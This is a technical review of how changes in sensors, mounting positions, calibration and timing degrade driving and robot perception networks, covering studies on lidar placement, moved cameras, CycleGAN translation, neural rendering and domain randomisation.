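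The detector in *MambaFusion*, which fuses camera and lidar data, kept 96.7% of its original nuScenes detection score (NDS) under a camera rotation error of 0.5°. NDS combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. With a module that learns to align the two sensors' data, the detector kept 98.1%. At 2°, it scored 6.5 points higher with the module than without it.

*MapLightning* (2026) found larger losses for networks that draw a map of the road from several cameras. One existing method uses the extrinsic calibration to project the images onto the ground. Its mAP on nuScenes fell from 26.7 to 12.8 under the largest rotation errors tested and to 7.5 under the largest position errors. The MapLightning network does not take extrinsic calibration as an input, and its mAP stayed at 35.3. However, the test altered only the calibration values, not the images. A network without calibration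 input has to learn the cameras' positions from its training images, so it may still fail if a camera really moves.

### Distance from a single camera

A single camera does not measure distance, so a network has to infer it, for example from an object's apparent size. An object of height H that appears h pixels tall is at the distance

Z = fH/h.

A network trained on images from one camera can learn this relation with that camera's focal length built in. The table shows what happens when a network trained with f = 1,000 receives other cameras' images of a 1.7-metre pedestrian 50 metres away.

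| Focal length of the camera in use | Height of the pedestrian in the image | Distance the network infers |
|---|---|---|
| 800 pixels | 27.2 pixels | 62.5 m |
| 1,000 pixels | 34 pixels | 50 m |
| 1,250 pixels | 42.5 pixels | 40 m |

The shorter focal length is dangerous because it makes the pedestrian seem farther away than they are. Suppose the car needs 45 metres to stop and starts braking when the inferred distance falls to 45 metres. With f = 800, the true distance is then 36 metres. With f = 1,250, the car starts braking at 56 metres, which leaves enough room but is unnecessarily early and may surprise the driver behind.

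A new lens can change f, and so can resizing the image, because f is measured in pixels. If software shrinks an image from 1,920 to 1,536 pixels wide, and its height in proportion, a focal length of 1,000 pixels becomes 800.

A change in camera height can also cause a network to misjudge distance, because closer objects on a flat road appear lower in the image. If a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the point where a car 30 metres ahead touches the road appears 50 pixels below the horizon. From a height of 2.26 metres, it appears 75 pixels below, which at the old height would correspond to a distance of 20 metres. From 0.8 metres, it appears 27 pixels below, which would correspond to 56 metres. Lowering the camera is therefore the more dangerous change, because the network may place the car farther away than it is.

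Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in the driving simulator CARLA in their paper *CHARM3R*. They trained GUP Net, which predicts three-dimensional boxes around objects from a single image, on images taken from the height of a passenger car's camera. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, its AP was 53.8 on a 100-point scale. It fell to 9.5 with the camera 0.70 metres lower and to 7.2 with the camera 0.76 metres higher. At the looser threshold of 0.5, AP fell from 76.5 to about 41 in both cases, so many of the boxes lost at 0.7 were misplaced rather than missing. When they replaced the predicted distances with the true ones, AP at 0.7 recovered to 34.8 for the lower camera and 39.0 for the higher one.

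On average, the detector overestimated distance by 0.53 metres from the lower camera and underestimated it by 0.63 metres from the higher one. These errors are in the directions expected from the geometry, but they are much smaller than in the worked example. The network probably also used other cues, such as apparent size, and some errors will have cancelled out in the average.

To correct this, Kumar and colleagues average the network's distance estimate with a second one, calculated from the known camera height and the point where the object meets the road. They report that the two estimates err in opposite directions, and that averaging them improves performance at new camera heights by more than 45%. However, their proof that the errors are opposite leaves out how the contact point shifts in the image when the camera height changes. With that shift included, the formula for the second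 estimate gives the exact distance on a flat road, so the errors they observed in it may come from the network misplacing the contact point.

### Measurements that arrive late

A car moving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds. If software combines a new camera image with a point cloud that is 100 milliseconds old, the car appears in two places 1.5 metres apart.

*AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) lists three causes of timing offsets between sensors. Sensors run at different rates, and some, including many radars, can't be triggered at the same time as the others. Programs competing for the same computer may delay or drop data. Sensors can also fail. Detectors, however, are usually trained on carefully synchronised data sets.

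Software can correct for the vehicle's own movement, as it does within a single lidar sweep, but this correction does not account for the movement of other objects. Suppose the vehicle is driving at 15 m/s towards a parked car and an oncoming car that is also travelling at 15 m/s. After 100 milliseconds, the parked car is 1.5 metres closer and the oncoming car 3 metres closer. The correction accounts for 1.5 metres in both cases, so it places the parked car correctly but the oncoming car 1.5 metres too far away.

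AsyncBEV is meant to remove the remaining error. It arranges the features from both sensors on a grid seen from above and predicts a velocity for each cell. It then multiplies this velocity by the time offset to calculate how far to move the older features. If the offset is zero, the features stay in place, so the module should do little harm when the sensors are synchronised. At an offset of 0.5 seconds, the largest in the test, it raised the NDS for moving objects by 16.6% for one detector and 11.9% for another, compared with correcting only for the vehicle's own movement.

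The module takes the offset as an input, so it depends on correct time stamps. A constant delay shared by all sensors is harder to notice than a delay in one, because the camera and lidar data still match. But the planner receives a scene in which the oncoming car is 3 metres farther away than it really is.

Walking robots are sensitive to much shorter delays. A network that controls the legs typically receives joint angles, and rotation rates and accelerations from an inertial sensor. If a knee turns at 10 radians per second, a reading 10 milliseconds old is wrong by 0.1 radians, or 5.7°. If the lower leg is 30 centimetres long, the foot is about 3 centimetres from the position calculated from that reading, and may touch the ground earlier or later than that position would suggest.

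Noise in joint-speed readings depends on the software as well as the sensor. Many robots calculate joint speed by dividing the difference between two successive angle readings by the time between them. If each angle has random noise of 0.001 radians, the speed has noise of 0.14 radians per second with readings 10 milliseconds apart, and 1.4 with readings 1 millisecond apart. A software update that samples ten times faster can therefore make the speed signal ten times noisier on the same hardware.

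Mounting errors affect inertial sensors too. A sensor tilted by 1° registers part of gravity as a forward acceleration of 0.17 m/s². Software that adds up this acceleration over two seconds estimates that a stationary robot is moving at 0.34 m/s. If a policy is trained in a simulator with exact, immediate readings, its training data contains none of these errors.

### Why a lidar detector depends on its mounting

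Most lidar detectors take as input the x, y and z coordinates of each point in a frame fixed to the sensor or vehicle. In the sensor frame of a lidar mounted 1.8 metres above the road, the road lies at z = −1.8 and the top of a 1.7-metre pedestrian's head at z = −0.1. For a lidar mounted on a bumper at 0.6 metres, these values are −0.6 and 1.1. Software can remove this difference by converting all points to a shared vehicle frame, but it cannot restore surfaces hidden from the new position or make the beams strike the same parts of an object.

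*GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem, the geometric shortcut. A detector that receives global coordinates can reduce its training error by learning where objects usually are instead of what shape they have. This works as long as the lidar stays in place. Mounting the lidar differently changes where objects and points appear in the data, and a detector that relies on position then makes mistakes.

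*Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) compares two real vehicles in Japan. The RoboTaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam lidars around it. The RoboBus has 40-beam and 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and front corners. The two data sets contain about 21,000 and 13,000 frames and use the same labelling rules.

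On the RoboBus, a CenterPoint detector trained on RoboBus data reached an mAP of 62.0, while one trained on RoboTaxi data reached 53.1. The table shows how further training changed the second detector's score on the RoboBus.

| Training data | mAP | Car | Truck | Bus | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTaxi only | 53.1 | 72.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
| RoboTaxi, then 10% of RoboBus data | 61.8 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
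| Both together | 64.5 | 75.0 | 45.5 | 86.6 | 51.2 | 63.9 |
| Both together, then selected layers on RoboBus | 65.6 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 89.5 | 54.0 | 62.6 |

The last row combines the study's two methods. Tanaka and colleagues first train one network on both vehicles, then fine-tune a copy for each, updating only the middle layers, which they expect to be most sensitive to sensor placement. Fine-tuning all layers gave 65.1, half a point lower, a difference that could be chance variation between training runs. On the RoboTaxi, the two methods together raised mAP from 63.3 after joint training to 64.7. Labelled data from the new vehicle produced the larger gain, since about 1,300 frames were enough to recover most of the loss.

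The class scores make it unclear how much of this loss came from the lidars. Buses account for 10.6 of the 12.5 points between the first and last rows. Even on its own vehicle, the RoboTaxi detector scored only 49.7 for buses, and adding RoboBus data raised this to 66.4. The RoboTaxi data may have contained too few useful examples of buses. The lidars also differ in beam count, so the study does not isolate the effect of their position. Pedestrian AP fell from 65.0 to 62.6 on the RoboBus and from 67.6 to 65.0 on the RoboTaxi while mAP rose, so a manufacturer that judged the retraining by mAP alone would miss the decline.

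### A competition with unseen lidar placements

*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition with a track on lidar placement. Teams received 8,000 labelled samples from the CARLA simulator, covering four placements, and the organisers tested their detectors on 10,000 CARLA samples with six other, undisclosed placements. The organisers' baseline detector reached an mAP of 0.605 and the winner 0.784. The gain is about 18 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms, though the paper describes it as an 18% relative improvement.

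Malić and colleagues won with GBlobs, which replaces global coordinates with a description of local shape. For a small neighbourhood of N points pᵢ, it calculates the mean and the covariance:

μ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ, Σ_cov = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The covariance describes how the points spread in each direction. For points on a thin upright pole, the spread is almost entirely vertical, while on a flat road it is horizontal. If the whole neighbourhood moves, every pᵢ and the mean μ shift by the same amount, so the covariance does not change. The mean does change, so software has to measure it relative to a nearby reference point to make the description independent of position. Tilting the lidar would still change the covariance.

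This description needs at least three points close together, and distant objects often have fewer. On the validation data, GBlobs beat global coordinates only up to about 28 metres. The winning entry therefore used GBlobs for objects within 30 metres and a second detector with global coordinates beyond that. At 50 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in about two seconds, so detecting a pedestrian any earlier still depended on the detector with the geometric shortcut.

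GBlobs' contribution to the victory is unclear. Malić and colleagues tested its effect only on the validation data, which had the four known placements, and report a gain of 1.7 points. However, the published class scores for the version without GBlobs average 0.889, not the stated 0.879, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. The researchers expect a larger effect on unseen placements but give no figure. The entry also combined predictions from ten altered copies of each point cloud, which added 1.1 points on the validation data.

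The competition ranked entries by mAP, and Malić and colleagues optimised for it by not predicting speed. The winner's average speed error was 2.57 m/s, compared with 0.58 m/s for the runner-up, whose mAP was only 1.9 points lower. The runner-up might be the better choice for a planner that has to predict where a cyclist is going.

### From the vehicle to the roadside

Viewpoint changes can be much larger when the same detector has to work on both a car and a roadside mast. Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic (2026), in *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems*, trained and tested detectors on simulated data from both. A detector trained on images from vehicle-mounted cameras had an average precision for cars of 0.51 on such images and 0.00 on images from roadside cameras. A detector trained on roadside images scored 0.67 on roadside images.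 The vehicle-trained detector also scored 0.00 for trucks, motorcycles and bicycles on roadside images.

The lidar detector trained on vehicle data scored 0.65 for cars on vehicles and 1.00 at the roadside. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to point clouds preserving more of a scene's three-dimensional structure when the sensor moves. This is plausible, but the higher score despite the new viewpoint suggests that the roadside test was easier. Many of the scores are exactly 0 or 1, which may mean there were very few objects, and Hallyburton and colleagues call the results illustrative. The results are weak evidence that a lidar detector can be moved safely, especially given the baseline's low score on unseen placements in the RoboSense competition.

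### Robot arms and moved cameras

A robot arm often uses a camera on a stand, which people can easily bump or remount. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The study moved the simulated camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or turned it by 2° to 10°. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for five of the ten policies tested.

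| Policy | Cameras | Original position | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Stand and wrist | 97.1 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w | Stand only | 95.3 | 16.8 |
| Nora | Stand only | 87.9 | 4.0 |
| OpenVLA | Stand only | 76.5 | 1.1 |
| WorldVLA | Stand only | 79.1 | 0.3 |

The first two policies are variants of the same model. The one with a wrist camera did much better, but the test never moved that camera, so its score is weak evidence of how well a robot would perform if its wrist camera shifted. Fei and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied conditions. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the test used the same kinds of camera movement as its training data.

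Newer policies are still sensitive to moved cameras. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across all the changes in LIBERO-Plus but only 60.9% with moved cameras, 14.9 points behind the best competitor. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeded in 88.1% of attempts with noisy images but 9.8% with moved cameras. Robustness to one kind of change in the input path is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to another.

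*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how policies express movements. Many use fixed axes, so "10 centimetres along the x-axis" may look like a movement to the right from one camera and a movement away from another. A policy trained with one camera can learn a fixed conversion from image directions to these axes, in effect memorising the camera's extrinsic calibration. The paper's own policy expresses movements in a local frame that it determines from the image, and reached 69.7% with moved cameras.

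Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, blacked out the wrist camera to measure the effect of the stand camera alone. In simulation, the success rate of a policy trained with the stand camera in one position fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when that camera was moved. Turning the camera in place reduced success to 45.7%, and moving it farther away reduced success to 1.1%.

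Huang and colleagues trained policies on pairs of images that show the same moment from two positions, and added a penalty if the policy responded to the two with different movements. With moved cameras, the penalty raised success from 79.8% to 87.2%. When they deliberately used images of different moments in the penalty, success dropped to 25.8%, so the method needs cameras that record at the same time. Cidon and colleagues used a similar penalty for photos from two phones, but applied it to the network's features.

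They also tested both versions on a real robot arm, which had to put a battery in a box, close a laptop and take headphones off a stand. After ordinary training with three camera positions, the arm succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from those positions, but in 48 of 90 from three new ones. With the penalty, it succeeded in 79 and 67 attempts respectively. When the camera was in a new position high above the table, the arm failed all ten attempts with the headphones after ordinary training, and succeeded in four with the penalty.

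In a simulation with a narrower range of training positions, the penalty helped when the camera moved sideways, changed distance or turned beyond that range. But when the training pairs included a camera raised by 8° and the test raised it by 15°, the version with the penalty did worse than ordinary training.

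## Converting the data or broadening the training

Huang and colleagues made a robot arm less sensitive to moved cameras by changing its training. Engineers can also convert the data. The aim of both methods is to avoid recording and labelling a complete new data set for every sensor and vehicle type.

The old network f learned from arrays x = p(s(w)), but the new sensor and software produce x′ = p′(s′(w)). A live converter g makes x′ resemble x, and the vehicle computes f(g(x′)). An offline converter h makes the old recordings resemble x′, and engineers train a new network on the results. They can also skip conversion and train one network on inputs varied enough that x′ is not unusual. Cidon and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning on photos from several phones. Camera control, as in Lens, acts before any of these methods by changing the image as the camera captures it.

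| Route | Where an error appears | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Live conversion | In the array from which the vehicle is about to act | Engineers beforehand, on samples; in operation, only an automatic monitor |
| Offline conversion | In the training examples, and through them in the new network | Engineers, who can inspect the converted data and test the network on real data from the new sensor |
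| Broad training | In lower accuracy, especially on sensors that the training covered poorly | Engineers, by testing on sensors they kept out of the training |

### Conversion by geometry

If two cameras differ only in focal length, rescaling converts one picture into the other. Engineers define a standard virtual camera, and the software moves each pixel to where that camera would have shown it:

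u_v = u₀ + (f_v/f)(u − u₀),

where u is the pixel's column, u₀ the column of the lens's axis, f the real focal length and f_v the virtual one. The same rule applies to rows. If a network was trained at a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the new camera has 800, enlarging the picture by 1,000/800 corrects the inferred distance of a pedestrian from 62.5 metres to the true 50. The pedestrian gains no detail, and the outer parts of the picture no longer fit into the network's input.

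Software can also correct for a camera that has rotated about its lens, except in areas that have left the field of view. Correcting for a change in the camera's position is harder, because near objects shift more in the image than distant ones. The software would need the distance at every pixel, and it would still have no data on surfaces hidden from the new position.

The simplest way to convert lidar data is to drop beams. Keeping every third beam of a lidar with 0.43° spacing gives a spacing of 1.29°, close to the 1.33° of a coarser model. If the beams are unevenly spaced, like those of the 80-beam lidar that Cui and colleagues measured, the software has to select them by angle. To convert in the opposite direction, it has to estimate two of every three beams, which means filling gaps of almost a metre at a distance of 40 metres.

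Beam dropping usually makes more sense offline than live. A manufacturer that switches to a finer lidar could thin the new data to suit the old network, but this would discard most of what the new sensor measures. In the Bosch recordings, the network trained on 32 beams did better on the 64-beam lidar even without conversion.

Triess, Dreissig and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation for LiDAR Perception*, describe a more elaborate method that combines several scans from a drive into one dense point cloud and then samples it at the angles of the target lidar. Moving cars would leave trails in the dense cloud, so the software has to remove their points from all scans but the current one.

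### A common sensor interface

A manufacturer could convert the data from all its sensors to one shared form instead of converting between each pair of sensors. *Towards Sensor Data Abstraction of Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (Reichert, Lang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an interface for this, defined as a learned mapping from one or more sensors to a unified input for neural networks rather than a fixed data format. In principle, a manufacturer could then reuse everything downstream of the interface on another vehicle.

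They support their case with an experiment in which a network had to work out the relative position of two image patches. The network apparently solved the task by using chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens produces, instead of the picture's content. A learned interface would have to remove such traces. Reichert and colleagues believe that a model trained on COCO can avoid this bias because its pictures come from many cameras, but that driving data sets lack this variety. They also suggest giving the network the sensor's calibration. CamConvs, an existing method that adds the camera's intrinsic values to the image, considerably improved distance estimates on pictures from unfamiliar cameras.

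The proposal includes no measurements. Reichert and colleagues leave open how far sensor positions and combinations can vary before the shared representation changes.

Existing standards are not designed to make the data distributions of different sensors match. In a 2021 document, AUTOSAR, an industry partnership for car software, described sensor interfaces as proprietary and different for each supplier. BSI's *Data communication between sensors and data fusion unit for automated driving functions* specifies an interface for objects, features and detections, but excludes raw data. A standard of this kind can fix a value's units and coordinate system, but it doesn't fix how often each value occurs, so two lidars could both comply and still produce data with very different distributions.

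### Geometry and learning between lidars

Triess and colleagues concluded in 2021 that only hand-built methods based on lidar geometry gave reasonable results after a change of sensor. They also found that changing the lidar consistently reduced performance more than changing the weather or location did. Re-estimating a network's internal averages on data from the new sensor is a common remedy for images, but it was not enough for lidar object detection.

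This conclusion is stronger than the comparison justifies, because the studies used different data sets, tasks and classes, and few had tried learned conversion. Most of those that had tried it applied image methods unchanged to lidar scans drawn as top-down images, and none produced realistic three-dimensional point clouds.

Five years later, *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) still describes methods that use sensor geometry as substantially more effective than generic ones. This statement summarizes the literature without adding a new comparison, and Rist and Triess also wrote the 2021 survey, so it does not independently confirm the survey's finding.

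The two approaches have also become harder to separate. *SimFuse3D* (2026) lists one method that combines beam resampling with training for consistent results at different densities, and another that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add points to sparse objects. A learned detector uses GBlobs, the hand-built shape description by Malić and colleagues. The evidence therefore doesn't overturn the 2021 finding, though a purely geometric method may no longer be the best choice.

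According to *Rethinking Cross-Sensor Domain Adaptation for Bridge Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2026), geometric methods work well when the data match their assumptions, but methods built for fixed lidar beams and a vehicle's viewpoint do not transfer directly to bridge scans taken from several positions. The same problem may arise with scans from a robot that climbs or flies.

### Image translation

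Geometric corrections cannot remove differences in colour, texture and noise, and engineers often have no formula for doing so. Image translation instead trains a network to make the conversion. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, the best-known method. It needs only a collection of pictures from each source, such as the new camera and the old one, and the two collections need not show the same scenes.

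A generator G converts x into a picture G(x). A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a picture is a genuine y. Training uses the adversarial loss

L_adv = E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))],

where E is the average over a collection. The discriminator's training raises this value and the generator's training lowers it. If D gives genuine pictures a probability of 0.9 and converted ones 0.1, the loss is −0.21. If D can no longer tell them apart and gives both 0.5, it falls to −1.39.

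The adversarial loss compares collections, not individual pictures. G could turn every street into some other plausible street, and D would have no reason to object. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a second generator, F, for the opposite direction and add a cycle-consistency loss:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. It penalises the two generators if a picture does not return to its original state after conversion in both directions. The total loss consists of an adversarial loss for each direction plus 10 times L_cyc.

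This still doesn't guarantee a faithful conversion. Suppose half the streets in each collection contain a pedestrian. G could remove the pedestrian from these streets and add one to the others, while F does the reverse. To pass the cycle test, F would need to restore the missing pedestrian exactly, which it can do if G leaves faint traces in the picture. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, reports that CycleGAN has learned to hide features of the original picture in the converted one.

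### Making real images look simulated

Robot developers have used live conversion to run simulation-trained networks on real robots. In *VR-Goggles for Robots*, Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2018) trained a network in a simulated office to drive a small robot to a chair. They put a converter between the real robot's camera and the network to make the real office look like the simulated one. Moving to a new environment requires training a new converter, typically on about 2,000 images, but not retraining the driving network.

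The converter is a CycleGAN with an additional loss against flicker. Generators of this kind shrink the image internally by a factor K. If the camera's view shifts by a number of pixels that is not a multiple of K, the converted picture can change substantially. The shift loss,

L_shift = E‖shift(G(x)) − G(shift(x))‖²,

penalises any difference between converting first and shifting first, for random shifts of 1 to K − 1 pixels.

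Without conversion, the robot never reached the chair in the real office, and it often stood still or turned on the spot with the chair in view. It succeeded in 60% of runs with plain CycleGAN and in 100% with the shift loss. The system ran 13 times per second on a small on-board computer, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel about 8 centimetres between decisions, and a car at 50 km/h more than a metre.

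James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, trained a converter without any real images. Their method, RCAN, renders each simulated scene twice, once with random lighting and random textures from more than 5,000 images, and once in a "canonical" version with a fixed light and plain colours for the background, tray and robot arm. The converter learns to turn the random version into the canonical one, and its output can be compared with an exact counterpart for every training picture. They expected the converter to treat a real image as one more random version.

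They tested RCAN on robot arms that had to pick unfamiliar objects out of a tray. Each arm made 102 attempts. The table shows the percentage of successful grasps before and after further training on the real robots.

| Original training | No further training | 5,000 real grasps | 28,000 real grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, canonical look | 21 | 30 | – |
| Simulation, mild randomisation | 37 | 85 | – |
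| Simulation, medium randomisation | 35 | 77 | – |
| Simulation, heavy randomisation | 33 | 85 | 92 |
| Simulation with RCAN | 70 | 91 | 94 |
| 580,000 real grasps | 87 | 85 | 96 |

All the simulation-trained networks succeeded in 98 or 99% of simulated attempts, so their simulated scores did not predict the differences on the real arm. RCAN had a large advantage at first, but most of it disappeared after 5,000 real grasps, which took about a day to collect.

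RCAN's failures show how a live converter can cause errors in the network that uses its output. The generator reproduced the gripper less accurately from real images than from simulated ones and sometimes left artefacts there. Because the objects were small, the network had difficulty distinguishing an artefact from an object in the gripper. It therefore seldom reopened an empty gripper to try again, which a network trained on real grasps does often. It regained this ability after training on 5,000 real grasps. James and colleagues attribute the recovery partly to giving the network the original image as well as the converted one.

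Both experiments are from 2018, and translation networks have changed since then. The tests took place indoors, where a mistake meant only that a robot missed a chair or failed to grasp an object.

### Converting a data set for a smaller car

Engineers can use much slower methods when they convert data offline. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) examines a typical case at Mercedes-Benz. A carmaker has labelled recordings from an SUV and wants to equip a subcompact car, whose cameras are lower and closer together.

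Real data sets from different vehicles also differ in their streets and traffic, so Embacher and colleagues built a simulated one, CamShift, in CARLA. They placed two sets of six cameras with identical optics on one virtual vehicle, which recorded the same scenes at the same moments. The second set was 50 centimetres lower, with 90 centimetres less between front and rear cameras and 20 centimetres less between left and right. The data set has 700 scenes for training and 150 for validation, recorded in different virtual towns.

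To convert the SUV recordings, Embacher and colleagues used neural rendering. For each scene, a network learns from all the images what is at every point in space and how it looks from different directions. In the basic form of the method, software calculates a pixel by following its line of sight through the scene and blending the colours along it:

C = Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ Πⱼ<ᵢ(1 − αⱼ),

where cᵢ is the colour at the i-th point, αᵢ is its opacity, and the product is the share of light that the points in front let through. Once the network has learned the scene, the software can draw it from a camera position where no camera has been. Their version represents moving road users separately from the static surroundings, for which it needs labelled three-dimensional boxes. A version without these boxes distorted road users when seen from the new position.

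Embacher and colleagues trained six detectors on each kind of data. The table gives mAP on a 100-point scale, always measured on ordinary simulated images from the subcompact car.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact data | Trained on SUV data | Trained on converted SUV data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
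| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Conversion reduced the average cross-sensor gap from 18.5 points to 7.8. Much of the problem was that detectors put objects in the wrong place. Training on SUV data raised the average position error by 0.34 metres, while training on converted data raised it by only 0.09 metres. Performance fell about as much when detectors were trained on subcompact data and tested on the SUV, so neither vehicle's data was inherently better for training.

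Recovery varied widely around this average. DETR3D, PETR and StreamPETR, which search the images for a limited number of possible objects, recovered between 70 and 82% of their losses. The two BEVFormer detectors, which use the camera calibration to match pixels to the cells of a fixed grid seen from above, had lost the least and regained only 1 to 2 points. For this change of vehicle, choosing the right detector helped more than converting the data, since BEVFormer trained on unconverted SUV data still outperformed every detector from the other families trained on converted data.

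BEVDet is an exception, because its mAP hardly changed even though its position error fell from 1.05 to 0.77 metres. A further test suggests that the rendering held its mAP down. When Embacher and colleagues rendered the SUV images from their original position and trained BEVDet on them, it scored only 24.6 on ordinary SUV images, compared with 44.2 after training on ordinary images. The viewpoint was the same, so the loss must come from the rendering. The conversion seems to have replaced a mismatch in viewpoint with one in image quality.

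Before converting a scene, the software draws it from the original camera position and compares the result with the real images. This check is useful but somewhat optimistic, because images drawn from a new position are worse. They scored 25.5 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 28.4 for the original position. Embacher and colleagues could compare the new views with true images in CARLA, but a carmaker can do this only if it has recorded some scenes from both camera positions.

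Computing time is less of an obstacle. Learning one scene took about 1.5 hours, so 700 scenes need roughly 1,000 hours, which a company can divide among many computers. But both vehicles were simulated, and Embacher and colleagues name bad weather and fisheye lenses as open problems for real recordings. The study also changed only the cameras' positions, so the result doesn't show how well neural rendering would imitate a new image sensor or ISP.

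### Objects that a converter adds or removes

The most serious objection to learned conversion, that it can add or remove important features, comes from medicine. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained networks to convert one type of brain scan into another. Half of the original scans showed a tumour. For CycleGAN, they varied the share of tumours in the target collection from 0 to 100% in eleven steps. As this share rose, a separate classifier diagnosed tumours in a larger share of the converted scans. CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans when the target collection had none, and added them to healthy patients' scans when every target scan showed one.

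Both errors follow from the adversarial loss. If no genuine target picture contains a tumour, a tumour marks a picture as converted, so the generator lowers its loss by removing the tumour. Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, and their classifier was right only 80% of the time, but driving data can be just as unbalanced. Suppose the old camera's recordings come mainly from motorways and the new camera is used in a city. Training a live converter to match the old recordings would reward it for erasing pedestrians, and the detector would receive a clean picture of an empty road. If the old recordings came from a city and the new camera were used on motorways, the converter might add pedestrians, and the car could brake unnecessarily. Zhang and colleagues report that CycleGAN often replaces one kind of object with another when scenes contain many kinds.

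Engineers can add a consistency check. Zhang and colleagues describe a semantic loss in which a network f_S labels every pixel before and after conversion, and the training penalises any disagreement:

L_sem = E[CrossEnt(f_S(x), f_S(G(x)))],

where CrossEnt measures how far the two sets of labels differ. However, f_S learned from simulated images and may already overlook a pedestrian in the real one. Deleting that pedestrian would then cost nothing. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* suggests a local reconstruction loss, which checks marked areas of the picture separately. This needs annotations, but it could protect small objects that hardly affect the average over a whole image.

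Paired pictures also help. Cohen and colleagues trained another network to minimise only the pixel-by-pixel difference from the correct scan. It had the least bias of the three methods, although it failed on tumours if its training data contained none. A manufacturer changing cameras could obtain pairs by mounting both cameras on one car, but the pictures would also differ slightly in viewpoint.

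Geometric conversion limits what can go wrong. Beam dropping can remove a pedestrian's last few points but cannot add any, and engineers can use the beam angles to calculate the distance at which those points disappear. Neural rendering is less predictable because it has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded. However, it learns each scene from images of that scene, and no discriminator compares its output with other streets.

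The strongest protection is to convert only offline. Cohen and colleagues explicitly don't discourage using translated images as additional training data. *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, Martini's guidance page for developers of automated vehicles, recommends generated scenes and weather for training because no data set can cover every situation. If a converter erases one pedestrian from a training image, the network learns from one wrong example among thousands, but if it erases every distant pedestrian, the network learns to ignore them. Engineers can detect this by testing on real, unconverted images from the new camera. If they convert the test images too, the same pedestrians may disappear from the test.

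### Training on many kinds of input

Domain randomisation varies the appearance of simulated training scenes, for example their textures, lighting and camera positions, so that real images look like one more variation. Training on data from several real sensors follows the same principle. With sensor configurations c, training minimises

Σ_c π_c E[ℓ(f(p_c(s_c(w))), y)],

where π_c is the share of the training data that comes from configuration c. If a camera supplies 2% of the data and the network's error rate on it rises from 10 to 60%, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. Engineers therefore have to look at the result for each sensor separately.

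In James and colleagues' grasping experiment, networks trained with randomisation alone succeeded in 33 to 37% of grasps, compared with 21% for a network trained on one fixed appearance. After further training on 5,000 real grasps, the randomised networks reached 77 to 85%, while the fixed-appearance network reached only 30%. Randomisation was thus a poor substitute for real data, but it prepared the networks to learn from such data.

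Zhang and colleagues compared varied training data with live conversion in CARLA. They trained driving networks on one or three kinds of weather and tested them in heavy rain, on routes with other traffic. Without conversion, no network completed a route. With conversion by VR-Goggles, the networks trained on one kind of weather succeeded in 32% of attempts, and the network trained on all three succeeded in 56%. Weather changes the world rather than the sensor, and three kinds are not much variety, but the result suggests that broader training and conversion complement each other.

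The variation also has to be realistic. Zhou and colleagues' robot arm, for example, benefited from training with error patterns learned from its real depth camera, but not from training with random noise. For lidar, *PSA-SSL* (2025) criticises random beam resampling as unrealistic. Its method recalculates each training scan for a different beam arrangement and mounting position, including the distortion caused by the vehicle's movement.

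Rist and colleagues instead train the network to predict more from each scan. They combine successive scans into a dense scene and train the network to label the points in that scene and to recognise the empty space between the lidar and the first surface its beam hits. The input remains a single scan, or a few scans for sparse data. Engineers can drop the extra output when the network is in use, so it adds no computation on the vehicle. The training uses no data from the target sensor.

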